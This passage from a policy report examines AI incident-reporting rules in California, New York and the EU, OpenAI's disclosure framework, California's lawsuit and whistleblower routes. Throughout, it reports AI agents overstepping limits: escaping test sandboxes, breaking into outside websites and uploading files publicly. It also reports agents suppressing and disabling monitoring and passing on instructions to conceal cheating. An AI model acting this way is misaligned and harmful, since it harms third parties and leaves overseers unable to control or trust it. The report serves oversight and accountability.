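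Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted its protocols were not good enough. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, conceded that the inbox was also a problem, because staff checked it only once a day and it received hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not.

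The next table shows when a first report would have been due under each rule if it had applied to this incident. It treats 12 August as the day of discovery, though OpenAI may have found the break-in earlier.

| Rule | Due, counting from 12 August | How late the 10 September email was | Due, counting from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | 21 June |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 17 August | 24 days | 23 June |
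| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | 3 July |
| Article 73, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | 3 July |

Probably none of these rules applied. The break-in hurt nobody, so under SB 53 only the deception category could have covered it, and the published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The RAISE Act and Article 73 were not yet in effect. The EU rules are also a poor fit for an internal model that broke into a website in Australia.

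OpenAI missed even the longest of these deadlines by two weeks, but it could have argued under New York's rule that its email was on time. If it had not determined what happened until early September, after checking the facts, the 72 hours might have started then. That argument would be weaker in California, where the 15 days start at discovery, although SB 53 does not specify how certain a company must be before it has discovered something.

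Even a report made on time might not have helped Services Australia. Under all four rules, the company reports to a regulator in the United States or Europe and is not required to tell the victim. Cal OES could have received a report on 27 August while the portal stayed open to attack.

### Why deadlines don't make companies look

A larger weakness of all current and upcoming deadlines is that they start when the company learns of an incident, and a company that doesn't look for incidents won't learn of most of them. About two-thirds of the delay in the Medicare case came before 12 August, and during that time OpenAI would have complied fully with every rule in the table.

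Suppose two labs have the same accident in June. One spends the summer searching its old records, finds the accident in August and must report it within days. The other doesn't search, so it never has to report the accident. It is no worse off under the law, and it avoids both the work of searching and what followed OpenAI's email, which included a government taskforce and questions about whether OpenAI had committed a crime. The released documents give no sign that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion on its own, so the intrusion might have stayed unknown without OpenAI's search.

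Labs do have other reasons to look for incidents. They need to fix their own security flaws, and an incident is more embarrassing when an outsider exposes it first, as with RubyGems. But embarrassment is a strong reason only when an outsider is likely to find out, so it is weakest for accidents inside the lab, where the authorities depend most on the company.

Counting the deadline from the event would not solve the problem. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have passed on 3 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report. A company that discovered an incident after the deadline would already be in breach, which would give it a reason to keep quiet.

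A duty to search would address the weakness more directly, and the EU has the beginnings of one. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. The Code of Practice suggests ways to do so, such as following media and police reports, research papers and incident databases, and telling users and other companies how to report problems. But these methods mostly catch harm already visible outside the lab, and would not have uncovered an agent's activity in an internal test.

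California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published framework how it identifies critical safety incidents. The law doesn't specify how often the developer must check its logs or how much of its models' activity it must cover, so a developer could describe a very limited search and still comply.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

In early September 2026, after press reports about the German wiki, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On 16 September it published its own standards in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on specific cases. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited until it could combine several cases or add them to a system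 card. It now intends to publish sooner, even when it hasn't fully explained or fixed the behaviour (EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*).

Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case of unexpected model behaviour. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* described three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish a case that needs little further work within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

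The framework covers far more events than the laws do. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, whether or not it harms anyone. In one of the six cases, an unreleased model in training passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. That comes close to SB 53's deception category, but it would be hard to argue that it materially increased catastrophic risk. In another, from April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Probably none of the laws would have required a report on either case.

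OpenAI's framework is weakest for the most serious incidents. The EU Code shortens the deadline for some of the most dangerous events, but OpenAI sets time limits only for simpler cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track with no fixed timetable, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare break-in was not among the six reports, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Tom's Hardware attributed the omission to the same track, on which OpenAI promises only to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" when a case affects someone else.

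There are good reasons to publish such cases more slowly. A public report on a security flaw can help attackers before the victim has repaired it, and the victim may not want publicity. On 18 September, after reading about the new framework, a staff member in Gallagher's office asked whether OpenAI would soon publish the Medicare case. Services Australia's security chief replied that he would contact the company, and later wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented (Information Age). A company can file a confidential report with an authority early without revealing the flaw to attackers. OpenAI's framework concerns public disclosure, so it can't replace a legal duty to report the slowest cases.

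OpenAI also chooses what to publish. It said the six reports describe individual cases and should not be read as evidence of how often its models misbehave. To know whether such behaviour was becoming more common, an authority would need the cases OpenAI decided against publishing and some measure of how many runs the company had searched. OpenAI faces no legal penalty under the framework if it publishes late or not at all. It has called the framework a work in progress and says it is developing ways to report safety incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

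### Reporting rules in other countries

Australia was not unusual in lacking a binding duty for AI developers to report incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covered 19 countries and the EU, but not the United States or China. None of the 20 jurisdictions was home to a company that trains models at the American frontier threshold. Between June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, and outside experts checked the results. When a complete search found no rule, the researchers recorded that as a finding.

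The search turned up 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues tested each for four elements: who receives the report, what kind of event triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Only six of the 27 set a defined deadline, and 19 gave no consequence for failing to report. Just three had both a deadline and a consequence:

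- Article 73 of the EU AI Act;
- a 2026 addition to the Act that applies the same schedule to certain providers, who report directly to the AI Office;
- a Brazilian resolution on the use of generative AI in the courts, which sets a deadline of 72 hours.

Article 55, the EU's main rule for frontier models, is not on this list because its only deadline is "without undue delay". A regulator could surely show that a year's delay was undue, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. But in a case like Medicare, the company and the regulator could argue for a long time about whether four weeks of checking facts was too long.

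Nine provisions apply to companies that provide AI models or systems. Three of these are binding and in force, all from the EU. Elsewhere the duty to report usually falls on other organisations, such as banks, online platforms or public bodies, often because an older reporting system already covered them. India's computer emergency team, for example, added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. South Korea has a binding law on AI developers, but its reporting rule is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, though two of them, France and Germany, are subject to EU law.

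These counts describe the text of the rules, and the study did not check whether anyone files reports. One record could cover a whole section of a law, so a high count doesn't mean a strict regime. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses, but they defined a reporting provision as one that required actual harm, and they acknowledged that their data would have missed a duty limited to near misses. The rules they did find often depend on the company's judgement. Under the EU Code, for example, the AI Office may learn of a near miss only if the provider thinks the event has seriously undermined its earlier case that the model is safe. Developers see the problems first and also decide whether to pass them on, a situation Schwab and colleagues call "detection asymmetry".

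*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reached similar results with a different method. It rated how prepared 24 countries were on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while 16 had them for identifying and monitoring signs of risk. The ratings measure readiness, so they don't show how quickly a company in any of these countries would have to report, or to whom.

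Seven of the 24 had stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and running joint exercises. Such arrangements matter in cases like the Medicare one, where the evidence was in the United States and the vulnerable server was in Australia. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the 27 provisions requires anyone to combine reports from different providers, so even within a single country, authorities could receive reports of the same failure from three labs without realising that the incidents were related.

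## What an authority does with a company report

Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer files under SB 53, but the Act gives it no power to demand documents, inspect systems or fine anyone. The European Commission can do all three. In California, if a report suggests that a company broke the law, it falls to the state Attorney General to pursue the matter. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued it in November, but he relied on general powers much older than SB 53.

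### How California handles a report

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page for the state's hub on cyber threats, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Large frontier developers submit their periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use through the same portal.

Cal OES can choose whether to review a report from the public. The text the California Legislature passed doesn't define a review, set a deadline for one, or require Cal OES to reply to the company or check the company's account. Suppose a company reports that a model disabled its monitoring for five hours and that no data left the cluster. Cal OES could ask for the network logs that would confirm this, but the company could refuse.

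How the office separates urgent reports from trivial ones also matters. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. At least one specialist has since joined Cal OES, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report while at Oxford.

Cal OES may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, it must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list doesn't include other AI companies, foreign governments or the victim of the incident. If OpenAI had told Cal OES about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, the office could have alerted the US federal government, which might then have told the Australian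 government. The Act doesn't clearly authorise Cal OES to warn Services Australia directly.

The Attorney General's office is presumably an appropriate state agency, so a report can reach the only official who can sue for a penalty under the Act. He can sue only large frontier developers, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

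A company violates the Act if it fails to report an incident as required, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published framework. The Act provides a defence for a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but not for a failure to report. So a company that honestly misjudged whether an incident had to be reported could still be liable, though a court might treat the violation as minor.

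### New York and the European Union

New York's duty to report begins in January 2027, so its new office in the Department of Financial Services has no reports to handle yet. The department has some experience with incident reports, since it already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Governor Hochul's office said the new office will assess large frontier developers and issue a report every year. As in California, the Attorney General brings the lawsuits. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

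In the EU, the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which can investigate and punish as well as receive reports. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't specify what the AI Office must do with a report on a general-purpose model, but other articles let the Commission follow one up:

- Article 91 allows it to require documents and information from a provider by a set date.
- Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and to appoint independent experts for the work.
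- Article 93 allows it to request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the reporting duty, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

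The table compares the three authorities as of November 2026.

| Authority | What it must do with a report | Who can compel more information | Who can punish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Review it; produce a yearly summary from 2027 | The Attorney General, under general powers | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York's new office, from 1 January 2027 | Issue a yearly report | The Attorney General, under general powers | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
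| AI Office | Not specified in Article 55 | The Commission | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A regulator's power to ask questions probably matters more than the size of the fine. OpenAI's reports on its own incidents left out facts that outsiders needed, and a regulator that can only read such reports cannot get those facts. The Commission can send the company questions the day after a report arrives, whereas California's Cal OES would first have to persuade another agency to open an investigation.

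### How much the public finds out

Cal OES doesn't give a count of the reports it has received on its reporting page, and SB 53 doesn't require one before the office's first annual summary, due in 2027. In Europe, OpenAI reported at least two incidents to the AI Office: the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of the German wiki.

Cal OES must send the Californian summary to the Legislature and the Governor. The summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act doesn't mention publication, but a document sent to 120 legislators is unlikely to stay private.

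It will be hard to keep companies anonymous when there are so few of them. If SB 53 covers five to eight developers, as Brookings said, and Cal OES reviewed two incidents in a year, almost any detail could identify the company. The office may have to choose between a summary that exposes a developer and one that gives little more than the number of incidents. That number would also exclude every event that a company decided it didn't have to report.

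In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This resembles SB 53's deception category more closely than the Hugging Face attack does, because it involves internally used agents and the developer's own monitoring. To qualify, the behavior would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the matter to Cal OES, because nobody can obtain such a report through a public-records request.

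### Why the reports are secret

The Legislature says these reports are kept secret because they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". For example, an account of how agents got out of a sandbox would help an attacker who found the same software elsewhere before anyone had fixed it.

Confidentiality should also make companies more candid. A company that expects newspapers to publish its report will let its lawyers cut it to the legal minimum. In a confidential report, engineers can more easily admit that they ignored an alert or still don't understand what happened. Cal OES needs those admissions more than the few facts the law requires.

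SB 53 keeps reports secret only from the public. The Attorney General can receive them and sue the company that wrote them, and the Act contains no rule against using a report as evidence. A developer that fears a lawsuit more than bad press therefore gains little from confidentiality. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so it's too early to know how developers weigh the risk of a lawsuit against the risk of bad press.

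Much of the harm from secrecy falls on other labs. If they had known in May 2026 how OpenAI's agents were misusing its internal software store, labs with a similar store could have searched it for the same misuse that week. OpenAI published the details only in August. A report to Cal OES in May would not have helped other labs sooner, because the office has no duty to warn them and its yearly summary would have come out in 2027.

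Cal OES could soften this by issuing technical warnings that describe a flaw without naming the company. SB 53 doesn't require such warnings or clearly prohibit them. An exemption from the public-records law lets an agency refuse a request for a document, but it doesn't by itself stop the agency from telling people about a danger in its own words. Withholding the company's name would matter little to other labs, since the flaw is more important to them, but it would matter more to voters and customers, who may want to know which developer keeps having accidents.

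### California's case against OpenAI

In August 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He said the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information.

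A coalition of 15 other states also demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In a letter to Sam Altman, the attorneys general wrote that, based on "facts already in the public record," OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). Public facts were evidently not enough for an accurate account of the incident, since Pennsylvania's announcement said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, when the agents had escaped from an internal test.

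On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two older areas of law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people, and lets a court order the conduct to stop.

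Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. He claims the company promised secure sandboxes and constant oversight, then broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court had ruled on these claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* covered the filing.

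The complaint also contains a figure that no company report had made public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). IBTimes UK pointed out that the company had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control, so the 80 could include anything from a serious break-in to an agent that briefly visited a forbidden website.

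California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office told the press that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

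OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour of its models since July, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had identified.

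*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that evaluators such as METR had told Congress that many frontier companies mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This makes OpenAI look less exceptional than the complaint suggests, but it isn't a defence to a claim that the company misled people about its own safeguards.

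The dispute may also affect what other labs disclose. OpenAI gave Bonta's office a figure, which the office then used in a lawsuit and a press statement. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that it's safer not to compile such figures. But OpenAI gave the figure after Bonta's office had subpoenaed it, and without his investigation the public might never have heard the figure.

### Why the lawsuit doesn't rest on SB 53

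SB 53 is not one of the two claims, but it could still matter because a court can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so complying with it doesn't protect a company from such a suit.

Claiming that OpenAI had failed to report the Hugging Face attack would have been awkward for the state, because Bonta would have had to contradict Cal OES's view that the attack wasn't reportable. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it involves a death or an injury, and none of the incidents described in the complaint's introduction does. So on the public evidence, OpenAI could have lost control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of those incidents to California.

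Some of Bonta's other allegations come closer to falling under SB 53's rules on misleading statements and published frameworks. But he would have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, and show that the policies the company broke were part of its framework. The Unfair Competition Law requires neither, so a misleading promise about ordinary security can be enough.

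The penalty for each violation is much smaller, though. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted one violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

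For a company of OpenAI's size, the other remedies matter more. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 provides for neither. A judge who found for Bonta could order OpenAI to monitor its agents properly, whereas SB 53's penalty section only lets the state collect money after something has gone wrong.

### The private suit against five developers

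Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's reporting duty, which is a weakness if he is unwilling to. California has strong financial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reported that they had attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a future Attorney General might be more reluctant.

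The Unfair Competition Law also allows private lawsuits. In November 2026 four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). They allege that the companies can't reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. They want an injunction, a court order requiring the companies to stop the conduct.

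The private plaintiffs' case is more ambitious than Bonta's and probably harder to win. Bonta is challenging one company's testing and its promises about that testing, while the plaintiffs are challenging how an entire industry develops its most capable models. The companies can answer that no law forbids it. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which Bonta doesn't have to do.

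The evidence in the complaint's introduction comes largely from newspapers, executives' public remarks and a document that Anthropic filed for its share listing. The complaint lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs also cite reports that developers were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of similar events. California law keeps company reports confidential, so the plaintiffs could not have checked these claims against them, and most of the events would probably not have been reportable anyway.

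### Reporting duties and consumer-protection law

Consumer-protection law has an advantage over the reporting duties because it doesn't depend on a list of qualifying incidents. Bonta could act on the Hugging Face attack even though Cal OES had concluded that it wasn't reportable. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. In Canada, British Columbia has sued the company over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that it failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*). The allegation concerns a user's behaviour and has little to do with loss of control, but it may lead a court to consider whether an AI company can be liable for staying silent even where the AI incident laws don't apply.

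However, general powers are a poor way to discover incidents. An attorney general needs some reason to open an investigation, and in this case the reason was public disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he says he still lacks the details. If an incident leaves no trace outside the company, as when a model disables its own monitoring, he may never learn about it.

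A reporting duty can supply that reason before a victim or a journalist does. If California had required a report each time a developer lost control of an agent, Cal OES would have had about 80 dated descriptions before Bonta sent his subpoena, and he could have asked about the worst of them. This assumes OpenAI would have complied, and a company that withholds information from a subpoena, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did, might also withhold a report. But a missing report is easier to prove than an incomplete answer to a broad set of questions, because the state needs to find only one incident the company knew about and didn't report.

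On its own, consumer-protection law also gives developers an incentive to promise the public less. Much of Bonta's case depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, and a developer that had said less would be harder to sue for deception. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Those published commitments can then serve as evidence in a consumer-protection case, even if the company never has a reportable incident.

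## How an individual can report a lab to an authority

Anyone can report an incident at an AI lab to Cal OES under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Anyone who works with a lab can write anonymously to the EU's AI Office, which opened its channel in late November 2025. These routes leave large gaps because each accepts reports only from certain people or about certain kinds of event. A lab employee in San Francisco has the most choice of where to report. If someone finds a lab's agent on her own server, there may be no authority obliged to answer her.

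The table gives the position as of November 2026.

| Channel | Who may use it | Anonymous? | What a report can concern | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Breaches of the AI Act, including the rules on general-purpose models, and other harmful practices | Feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
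| AI Office complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, but not the main duties on models | A reference number and possibly a referral |
| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | No | Breaches of the main duties on models | A reference number and an examination by the Commission |
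| Cal OES portal | Anyone | Confidential, with no rule on anonymity | Critical safety incidents | Cal OES may review the report |
| California Attorney General | Employees, with wider rights for some safety staff | No guarantee | Violations of law and, for some staff, catastrophic risk | No fixed response |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone | Yes, but only through a lawyer if the person wants a reward | Companies that mislead investors | No fixed response |
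| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | A name is optional | Unfair or deceptive business practices | No decision on individual reports |

### The AI Office's three channels

The European Commission limits the whistleblower tool to people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They don't have to be employees. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), suppliers and people outside the EU can also use the tool. AIWI, which helps AI insiders raise concerns, advised the AI Office on the tool's policies, so its praise for the tool is not fully independent.

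A user describes the problem in any official EU language, attaches any documents and receives a secure inbox. Officials can send questions there, and the user can answer without giving a name. Pingen reported that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the user within 14 whether it can handle the case. AIWI wrote that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the user's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

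The user doesn't need proof of a violation. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models among the subjects a report can cover. An engineer who believes her lab has hidden a serious incident from the AI Office could therefore report it through this tool.

The complaints tool is open to everyone but is much less useful against a lab. The European Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents. The tool is only for complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. According to the trade publication PPC Land, these are mainly systems built by the developer of the underlying model and systems inside very large platforms such as YouTube. A complaint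 about ChatGPT could qualify because OpenAI developed both the system and its model, but a complaint about a model that OpenAI uses only in internal tests probably could not.

Complainants must give their name and contact details, a detailed description of the incident and the country where it occurred. If the complaint belongs with a national authority, the AI Office may forward it there with the complainant's consent.

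A third route, set out in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), does cover Articles 53 to 55. Only downstream providers, meaning companies whose own AI products run on another company's model, can use it. They email a signed form that explains why they qualify and what the model's provider did wrong. A company might use this route if it suspected that its supplier had not reported a serious incident caused by the model, but it would have to accuse a supplier it depends on, under its own name. According to PPC Land, the supplier can see the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps the personal data in it for ten years after closing the case.

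### Cal OES and the California Attorney General

A member of the public who uses the Cal OES portal must supply the same four items as a company, including the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Those reasons can be hard for an outsider to give. To report that a model deceived its developer, for example, they would have to explain how the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, without seeing the developer's logs or test results. Cal OES may then decide not to review the report.

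The Attorney General's route is mainly for employees. As enacted, the California Legislature's *CA SB53* gives special rights to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

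LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found it unclear which employees the law protects. It might cover only a few members of a safety team, or, read broadly, it could cover everyone who works on information security, since its definition of an incident includes unauthorized access to model weights. Other employees can report violations under California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who disclose illegal conduct but not those who disclose dangers that break no law. Neither law protects contractors, although LawAI thought that someone who worked full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court that she was an employee.

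Covered employees can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to LawAI, the office refers calls to whichever authority should review them, and SB 53 doesn't require these reports to be kept anonymous or confidential. The law also doesn't give callers a right to learn what happened to their reports, though it requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who use their internal channels.

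Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questioned whether "the Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. The rest of the Act largely settles that it means California's, because it requires the Attorney General to send the California Legislature a yearly summary of covered employees' reports. A more serious problem is that, according to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when someone reports a danger but the company has broken no law.

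### Federal agencies and Congress

SB 53 also protects covered employees' disclosures to "a federal authority". But LawAI pointed out in January 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. Federal agencies can act on parts of the problem under older laws.

The SEC protects investors, so an employee could report a lab for misleading them. For example, a lab might tell prospective shareholders that its test environments reliably contain its models while its engineers know of repeated escapes. This route should matter more as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. The SEC also pays whistleblowers rewards from the penalties it collects, and AIWI noted that people outside the United States received 20% of these rewards in 2021. But the SEC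 has little reason to get involved if a lab has honestly described a dangerous experiment to its investors.

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could act against a lab that made false promises to its customers about safety. Anyone can submit a report on its website. The FTC uses these reports to find patterns and choose investigations, but it doesn't resolve individual cases.

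A person can also write to a member of Congress, who can question a lab publicly. In a letter that Rep. Casar's office published, members of Congress asked Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies. They complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs, and called for hearings and a full investigation. An insider could tell members of Congress which logs to request. But a company can ignore a letter, and only a committee can issue a subpoena. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" under SB 53, as LawAI and Tech Policy Press have both noted, so an employee should consult a lawyer before writing.

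### Britain has no designated recipient

British law names the bodies, called "prescribed persons", to which workers can most safely report wrongdoing outside their company. In 2025, the list assigned each body particular subjects, such as personal data to the Information Commissioner and safety at work to the Health and Safety Executive. No entry covered the safety of AI models. Members of Parliament were also listed, but only for subjects assigned to another body, so they did not cover it either.

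The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, was not on the list and is not a regulator. A worker could still write to the Institute, and its staff would probably understand a technical report better than the staff of most regulators. But it could not fine a lab or order it to hand over records.

### A lab employee in San Francisco

The engineer in the hypothetical weekend case knows that her managers passed off the five-hour monitoring gap as a planned test. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the gap was a critical safety incident and that the company failed to report it, she can tell the Attorney General even if she is not a covered employee, because failing to report such an incident violates SB 53. She can also use the Cal OES portal and the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

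The Attorney General is probably her best choice, because he can demand records and sue. Cal OES could assess the technical details but couldn't compel the company to disclose them. The AI Office could compel disclosure and assess the details, but it might conclude that it has no power over an internal model that never reached the EU market.

Now suppose that nothing has gone wrong yet, but she believes that her company's newest model could help criminals plan devastating cyberattacks and that its safeguards are weak. The company has followed its published framework. LawAI noted that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a cyberattack that a human directs, however great the damage. Cal OES takes public reports only of incidents, and the Attorney General would have no violation to pursue. If the company sells the model in the EU, the best authority for her to report to may be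 in Brussels, because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If it doesn't, there is no suitable authority for her to report to.

### A contractor in London who tests models

A contractor in London works for a testing firm that a Californian lab hires before each release. She finds that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the lab tells her firm to leave the result out of its report.

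LawAI found that California's SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation, and as a contractor she is not a covered employee. She could submit a report through the Cal OES portal as a member of the public, but a dangerous test result is not a critical safety incident. If the lab later publishes a safety summary that misrepresents the tests, she could write to the California Attorney General, as any outsider could, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Britain has no body designated to receive what she knows.

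The AI Office's whistleblower tool suits her better. Her contract gives her a professional connection to the provider, and she doesn't have to live in the EU. Once the lab releases the model there, the AI Office can ask for the missing result and test the model itself. Before the release, or if the lab only uses the model internally, the AI Office may be unable to act. She would then have no suitable authority to report to when a warning would be most useful.

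### A member of the public with an agent on her server

A woman who runs a small web-hosting business notices that a program has logged in with a stolen password, copied files and left notes addressed to other agents. Nobody is hurt. She has no connection to any lab and doesn't know which one the agent came from.

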